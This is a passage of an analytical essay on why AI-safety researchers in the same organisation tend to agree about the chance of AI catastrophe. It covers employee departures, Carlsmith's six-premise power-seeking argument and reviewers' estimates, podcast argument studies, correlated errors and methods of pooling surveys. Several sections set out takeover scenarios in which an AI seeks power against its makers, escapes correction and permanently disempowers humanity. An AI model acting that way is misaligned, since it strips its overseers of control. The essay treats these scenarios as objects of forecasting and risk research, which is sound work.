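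Yudkowsky thought departures could also lead to influence, because undecided members who stay hear only one side. But his cases are anecdotes, and some of the history behind them is doubtful. He began with the claim that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy. One reader replied with an article on later studies of such groups, which found that most of the groups had made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. This weakens the claim about cults, but departures can change a group's average opinion whether or not that claim is true.

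### People who changed employer

Jacob Coxon's career fits sorting well at first. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he trained models at OpenAI and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. If many worried people made the same move, Anthropic's average estimate would rise and OpenAI's would fall without anyone changing their own estimate. That could produce the difference Coxon described between the two workforces.

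He then left Anthropic too. The most alarmed people at AI companies have the most reason to leave, so departures should make the remaining staff less worried on average. Kokotajlo and Duvenaud fit this pattern, and so may Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reports that Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, now works independently and supports Coxon's warning. But alarmed people also stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view, which had not happened after earlier resignations.

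Resignations are also a poor measure of sorting by p(doom), because people leave for other reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two departures in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. And someone who quit because their colleagues seemed too worried would probably not make the news.

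Coxon shared his Anthropic colleagues' alarm about AI but objected to racing, so he doesn't seem to have left over a disagreement about the danger. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he describes a consensus at the company that the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity". Departures like his separate people by what they think companies should do, which is closer to Tegmark's division than to a division by p(doom).

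*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the most detailed account of choosing an employer. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it about his own move in November 2025. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because its attitude to safety was closer to his own, and he counted "more colleagues with a similar focus" as a benefit. But he believed that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits.

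Carlsmith also feared that the company might be an echo chamber, and wrote that "people in general are quite epistemically permeable". He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but didn't rule out moving towards his colleagues' views, since they might be right. Because he published his views before joining, anyone can later check whether they changed.

Kokotajlo's estimates allow a rough check of this kind. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 65% before joining OpenAI in 2022, and at 70–80% in 2025, a year after he left. If less worried colleagues pulled his estimate down, the effect didn't last. But he is one unusually independent person, and he may have had different events in mind each time. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before Anthropic, would be a useful second case if his public figures were precise enough to compare.

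Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says of its staff that generally "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, International Business Times). Staff may become more worried as they absorb the company's outlook, which would be conformity. But the most worried people may also have joined earliest, stayed longest or won the most promotions, and senior staff may know more about what the models can do. His remark fits all of these explanations, and he gave no figures.

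### How small differences multiply

Shared premises could make colleagues agree even if hiring and departures played no part. Suppose four people who have never met divide AI catastrophe into four steps and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Ruth | Sam | Tom | Una |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI capable of taking over | 90% | 80% | 65% | 60% |
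| It seeks power against its makers' wishes | 85% | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 90% | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 80% | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| All four (multiplied) | 55% | 49% | 13% | 13% |

Ruth and Tom are never more than 30 points apart on a step, and both give every step at least a 50% chance. Yet Ruth's final estimate is more than four times Tom's. Ruth and Sam broadly accept the same premises and end up six points apart. A surveyor who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the people in each pair had been talking to each other.

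### Carlsmith and his reviewers

Carlsmith used a chain like this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He gave probabilities for six premises about events before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands its strategic situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists research, strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples of such tasks.
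2. People have strong incentives to build it.
3. Building aligned versions is much harder than building misaligned ones that people would still want to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters. The table shows the overall estimates people gave, which don't always equal the product of their estimates for each step.

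| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith himself | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
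| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

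Nate Soares of MIRI divided the argument differently and arrived at more than 77%.

Lifland's overall estimate is about six times Carlsmith's, although they agree exactly on the first and last premises. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises, where Lifland's figures are about twice as high.

The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect powerful AI that is hard to align, but they thought people would almost certainly stop it from taking over. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, they multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. After seeing their estimates, Carlsmith mostly kept his own because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, though he became somewhat less confident in it.

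Similar overall estimates don't always come from similar premises. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace thought the technology probably wouldn't exist by 2070 and probably wouldn't be so hard to align. He considered great damage almost certain only if he was wrong about both. The engineer expected the technology to exist and to be hard to align, but thought great damage unlikely even then. If they worked together, a survey of p(doom) would show them agreeing, even though they take opposite views on three of the six premises.

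The table can also show which premises divide people most. Eight of the outside reviewers gave all six premises at least 10%. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the variance in these people's totals can be split exactly among the premises:

| Premise | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 5. Disempowerment | 25% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 25% |
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 20% |
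| 4. Large-scale damage | 17% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 11% |
| 2. Incentives | 2% |

No single premise explains the disagreement. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, so the variance in their totals is about twice what it would be if their answers to different premises were unrelated. Field similarly found correlations between experts' beliefs about AI. With eight reviewers, some of this correlation could be chance.

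One possible explanation is that a more basic belief affects several premises at once. Another is that people begin with an overall figure and adjust the steps to fit, as Aird suspected he might have done with one of his own. Kokotajlo's overall estimate evidently didn't come from the steps alone, since his six figures multiply to 44% but his estimate was 65%. Like Soares, he distrusted splitting the risk into stages.

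### Design or emergence?

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, identified a candidate for such a basic belief. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks of AI. Their revised analysis from September 2026 covers 493 episodes from 2018 to 2026. They used language models to break each guest's case into premises and conclusions, then to compare optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other guests.

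This produced 9,182 pairs of arguments, of which 7,526 disagreed. The models then looked for the root of each disagreement, a conflict between premises that doesn't follow from another conflict. The last column of the table shows what would happen if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often it came up.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
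|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Truong and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can therefore anticipate and correct. Pessimists expect it to develop abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. Someone who expects emergence has reason to assign high probabilities to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises, which would explain some of the correlation among his reviewers.

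LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, so people can develop countermeasures along the way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that a catastrophe on this scale allows no second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether people could recover from AI's failures. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also differed mainly in their expectations about how the world works.

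The podcast study is better evidence of what separates the two sides than of what unites each one. The study used models to identify 38 distinct causal stories on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. The leading pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people, came from only 12 speakers. Pessimists may therefore share a general expectation of surprise without accepting the same detailed argument.

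Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but this doesn't test the models' later judgements about which disagreements were roots. Even better coding couldn't establish why guests came to hold their estimates, because a guest who had adopted an estimate from friends could still defend it on air with a coherent argument.

### Are the premises learned from the group?

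People seldom arrive at premises like these alone. A new researcher at MIRI will read what colleagues recommend and hear them explain why AI systems could develop goals nobody intended. A critic could therefore call shared premises an indirect form of conformity.

Learning an argument is different from yielding to a majority, however. A student who learns a proof can check each line, use it on a new problem and notice the teacher's mistakes, while a student who only adopts the class's answer can't. DeepMind's alignment team seems to have been more like the first student, since its members accepted some of Yudkowsky's arguments and rejected others.

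This reply is weaker for premises that nobody can check, such as how quickly governments will respond to a warning. A researcher may have little to go on except what her colleagues think, and small amounts of deference add up. If she puts each of six steps at 70%, her total is 12%. If she defers to more confident colleagues and raises each step to 80%, the total is 26%. She may still sincerely say that she worked out her p(doom) herself, since she never copied anyone else's.

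A group can also mislead people without pressuring them. If its reading list contains ten sound arguments for catastrophe and none against, a reader who judges every argument correctly will still end up too worried. This is social influence but not conformity, because she would have reached the same view if she had found the list in a library.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations make different predictions about four things that researchers could measure.

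| Measurement | Conformity | Sorting | Shared premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' first estimates | As scattered as those of similar people elsewhere | Already close to the camp's | Close to the camp's if they already accept its arguments |
| Change with tenure | Gradual movement towards colleagues' average | None in individuals, though the average shifts as people leave | Movement while they learn new arguments, then little |
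| Anonymous answers | Further from the camp's view than public ones, unless private beliefs have changed too | Same as public ones | Same as public ones |
| People who change employer | Movement towards their new colleagues | Same estimate, with a move to colleagues who share it | Same estimate unless they meet new arguments or evidence |

Very little public data bears on these predictions. For newcomers, there are statements like Carlsmith's, but apparently nobody has surveyed people when they were hired. AE Studio recorded how long its respondents had worked on alignment but published no question about p(doom), so Marks's remark is the main evidence on tenure. Bensinger published individual answers anonymously, but nobody has matched them with what the same people said in public. Kokotajlo's two figures are the closest thing to a comparison of views before and after a change of employer.

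Bensinger's 2021 survey could still provide a better test. Some respondents gave him their names, so he could ask them the same two questions again. The ten from FHI would be especially useful because the institute closed in 2024. Anyone still there had to leave whether or not they agreed with their colleagues, so sorting can't explain why they left, although it could affect where they went.

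## How much should agreement inside a camp count as evidence?

How much a camp's agreement should count as evidence depends on how likely its members are to make the same mistake. Twenty researchers who all put the chance of AI catastrophe near 90% might deserve the weight of twenty separate judgements, or of only two.

### Twenty people with the weight of two

A person's error is the distance between their estimate and the one the available evidence supports. When people err independently, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. Averaging can't remove an error everyone shares, such as one caused by a false premise they all accept.

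Let n people be equally accurate, with errors of variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The error of their average then has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m people who err independently, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 people, this is 20/2.9, or about 6.9, if r is 0.1, and 20/10.5, or about 1.9, if r is 0.5.

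| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

However large a camp is, it counts for at most 1/r independent people, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never outweighs two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision tend to be "remarkably low".

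Nobody seems to have measured r, the correlation between members' errors, for any camp in the AI debate. Close estimates don't reveal it, because accurate people also agree. Imagine two camps of 20 people with the same survey results, an average estimate of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. In the first camp, members have only individual errors, so the average is typically off by about 0.11 in log-odds, and the right figure is probably about 89–91%. In the second, members also share an error that is typically about 2 in log-odds, so the right figure could easily be 55% or 98.5%, and the 20 estimates provide about as much evidence as one.

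To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know the right answer, ideally to many questions. The outsider could estimate r from forecasts whose outcomes are already known, but people who make independent errors about next year's AI models might still share an error about extinction.

Selective hiring also weakens agreement as evidence. The three people with sealed envelopes above 85% had never met, so their errors were independent when they wrote their estimates. But if an institute hires only people like them, its staff will agree whether or not the danger is real. Their agreement is informative only if we also count the seven people the institute didn't hire.

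A camp with a low effective number of independent estimates can still be accurate. If twenty people have typical errors of 1 unit of log-odds, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by 0.72 units. The average of twenty independent people with typical errors of 4 units is worse, typically off by 0.89.

### How camp shares change a survey's average

A survey's average also depends on how many people answer from each camp. On the first question in Bensinger's 2021 survey, the mean was 70% among the five people who named MIRI as their employer and 18.7% among the 22 who named another. The average for all 27 is (5 × 70 + 22 × 18.7)/27, or about 28%. If only one of 43 respondents had named MIRI, and the two group means were the same, the average would have been about 20%.

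In the August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, one in 43 of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The survey went to researchers at organisations including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and at academic and policy centres that Bensinger didn't contact, but not at OpenAI or DeepMind. The respondents' mean estimate was 23%, about 17 points below the mean on Bensinger's second question.

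One of the survey's organisers attributed the difference to a combination of chance, wording, MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents, and possibly the influence of Bensinger's views or the forum discussion. An "existential catastrophe" may sound less likely than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction.

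On Bensinger's second question, the mean answer was 80% at MIRI and 27.8% at other named employers. Lowering MIRI's share of respondents from 5 in 27 to 1 in 43 would reduce the average from 37.5% to 29%, which is about half of the 17-point difference between the surveys. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect, because the 17 people who named no employer also gave high answers, and some of them may have worked at MIRI.

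Clarke and his co-organisers mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers expected. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they asked people to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then to estimate the probability of five scenarios:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically.
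- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some control of the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for every scenario except "other scenarios", where it was 20%. Individuals disagreed much more than these medians suggest. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave an answer of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

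Researchers who give the same total probability may therefore be worried about different events, so their agreement is weak support for any one scenario. They may also share fewer errors, since a flaw in the case for a sudden takeover by one AI needn't affect someone who mostly fears war. The field's best-known scenario is a single hostile AI, and 69% said they now thought it less likely than they did when they entered the field. The organisers point out that some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

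### Does social influence make a group less accurate?

Colleagues who influence each other probably share more of their errors. That influence doesn't necessarily make the group less accurate, and researchers have tested whether it does, using facts they can check.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich answer six questions five times each, including how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and, between rounds, saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for accurate answers. Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates more alike and made them more confident, but didn't significantly improve the group's collective estimate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's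 range, which made the range a worse guide for anyone seeking advice.

The students may still have benefited individually. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people estimate 10, 20 and 60% when the right figure is 20%. Their average of 30% has a squared error of 100, which is the average individual squared error of 567 minus a variance of 467. If all three then move to 30%, the group's average is no better, but the average individual squared error falls from 567 to 100. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, uses this relationship to argue that individuals in the Zurich experiment must have become more accurate, and cites a reanalysis of the data that confirmed it.

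Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people needed to hear each other's reasons as well as their numbers. They let groups of eight to ten students discuss each of 16 questions online for 90 seconds. The students' own estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions, while students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve on any. Estimates also became more alike on most questions. Gürçay and colleagues concluded that the benefit of sharing information outweighed the harm from losing independence. However, their main tests measured individual accuracy, which may have improved in the Zurich study too.

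Becker describes a larger experiment, run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in which the collective estimate also improved. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40, and another 320 people answered without seeing anyone else's estimates. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

| After two rounds of revision | Equal connections | One central person |
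|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of estimates | Fell 43% | Fell 42% |
| Error of the group's mean | Fell 10% | No reliable change overall |

In the equal networks, the more accurate people revised their estimates less and so pulled the others towards them. In the centralised networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Estimates ended up about equally close together in both kinds of network, so their closeness didn't show whether a group had become more accurate. A camp that formed around one prominent writer may be more like a centralised network, in which case its accuracy would depend heavily on that writer's.

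Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the collective estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation for the conflicting results in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no network structure was best for every question. Equal influence worked better when the first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and concentrated influence worked better when a few estimates were extremely high. A randomly chosen person is unlikely to have made one of those extreme estimates, so giving that person more weight can protect the average from them.

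Like-minded groups can become more accurate too. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) describes two online experiments in which Democrats and Republicans answered politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama, in networks containing only their own party. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate after people saw each other's answers. Although the two parties never communicated with each other, their beliefs also moved closer together, the opposite of what happened in Colorado.

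These results undermine the idea that a camp must be wrong because its members talk mostly to each other, but they don't show that such a camp is right about AI. Becker cautions that the participants wanted to be accurate and that groups with other motives might behave differently. The participants also gave numerical estimates for questions with known answers, whereas people in AI safety discuss arguments for years without learning whose estimate was best.

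### Can dependent agreement add evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a second opinion counts as further evidence if it depends on the first. On one view, a follower who repeats whatever a leader concludes adds nothing, because the follower would have said the same if the leader had been wrong. Yudkowsky's opinion would then count once, however many readers he persuaded. Critics reply that few people follow anyone so blindly. A reader who learned an argument from Yudkowsky might still have found a flaw in it, so the fact that she didn't is some evidence for the argument.

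Both points fit into a simple calculation. Ann endorses 80% of the sound arguments she reads and 20% of the unsound ones, so her endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by four. If the odds were even at the start and Ben then endorses the same argument, the final odds depend on how likely he was to join her if the argument was sound and how likely if it was unsound.

| How Ben forms his view | Joins Ann if the argument is sound | Joins Ann if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound |
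|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Ann | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Reads it but mostly defers | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| Judges it independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Checks Ann's reasoning for mistakes | 90% | 15% | 96% |

In the last row, Ben's opinion depends on Ann's but is stronger evidence than an independent opinion, because knowing how she reasoned helps him find her mistakes. Fenton and Neil raise the same possibility in *When 'dependent' expert reports might be more informative than independent ones*.

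How much agreement inside a camp counts as evidence depends on which row best describes the camp. Members of DeepMind's alignment team rejected several of Yudkowsky's arguments, so their acceptance of others is some evidence for those. A forum that dissenters tend to leave is closer to the first row, even if everyone who remains reasons carefully. Agreement between rivals usually deserves more weight, because they share fewer sources of error. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, both sides put the chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%.

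### Pooling by person, by camp or not at all

Counting every person equally in an average treats their errors as independent, while counting every camp equally treats each camp as one person. Weighting each camp by its effective number of judgements allows for errors that are partly shared. The next table does this for Bensinger's first question, with MIRI as one group and everyone else at a named employer as the other. It assumes that all 27 people are equally accurate and that the two groups' errors are unrelated.

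| Correlation inside each group | Weight on MIRI | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (per person) | 19% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% |
| 1 (per camp) | 50% | 44% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 moves the result halfway from one method to the other. Counting by camp stops a large institute from outvoting a small one, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the camps are defined. If each of the five employers counts as a camp, the pooled estimate is 31% instead of 44%. An institute could also double its weight by splitting in two.

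Averages of either kind can miss what the combined evidence supports. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to pool experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. The three researchers who pooled their alarming reasons are a simple case, since each had reached 67% alone but their combined evidence supported 97%. If they had all known the same reasons, pooling would have added nothing, but their average would still have been 67%. A survey therefore needs to collect reasons as well as estimates.

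The remaining option is to report each camp separately. A pooled estimate of 44% would hide the gap between MIRI and everyone else, which matters to any government whose threshold for action lies inside that gap. The argument for pooling is that decisions need a single forecast. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, argues that experts' probability distributions should be combined into one so that decisions use all available information.

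Nobody knows r, so I think surveys should publish each camp's estimates separately, along with the number of people in the camp. Someone who needs a single figure can then calculate it both per person and per camp. If the decision would be the same at 28% and at 44%, the choice of method doesn't matter.
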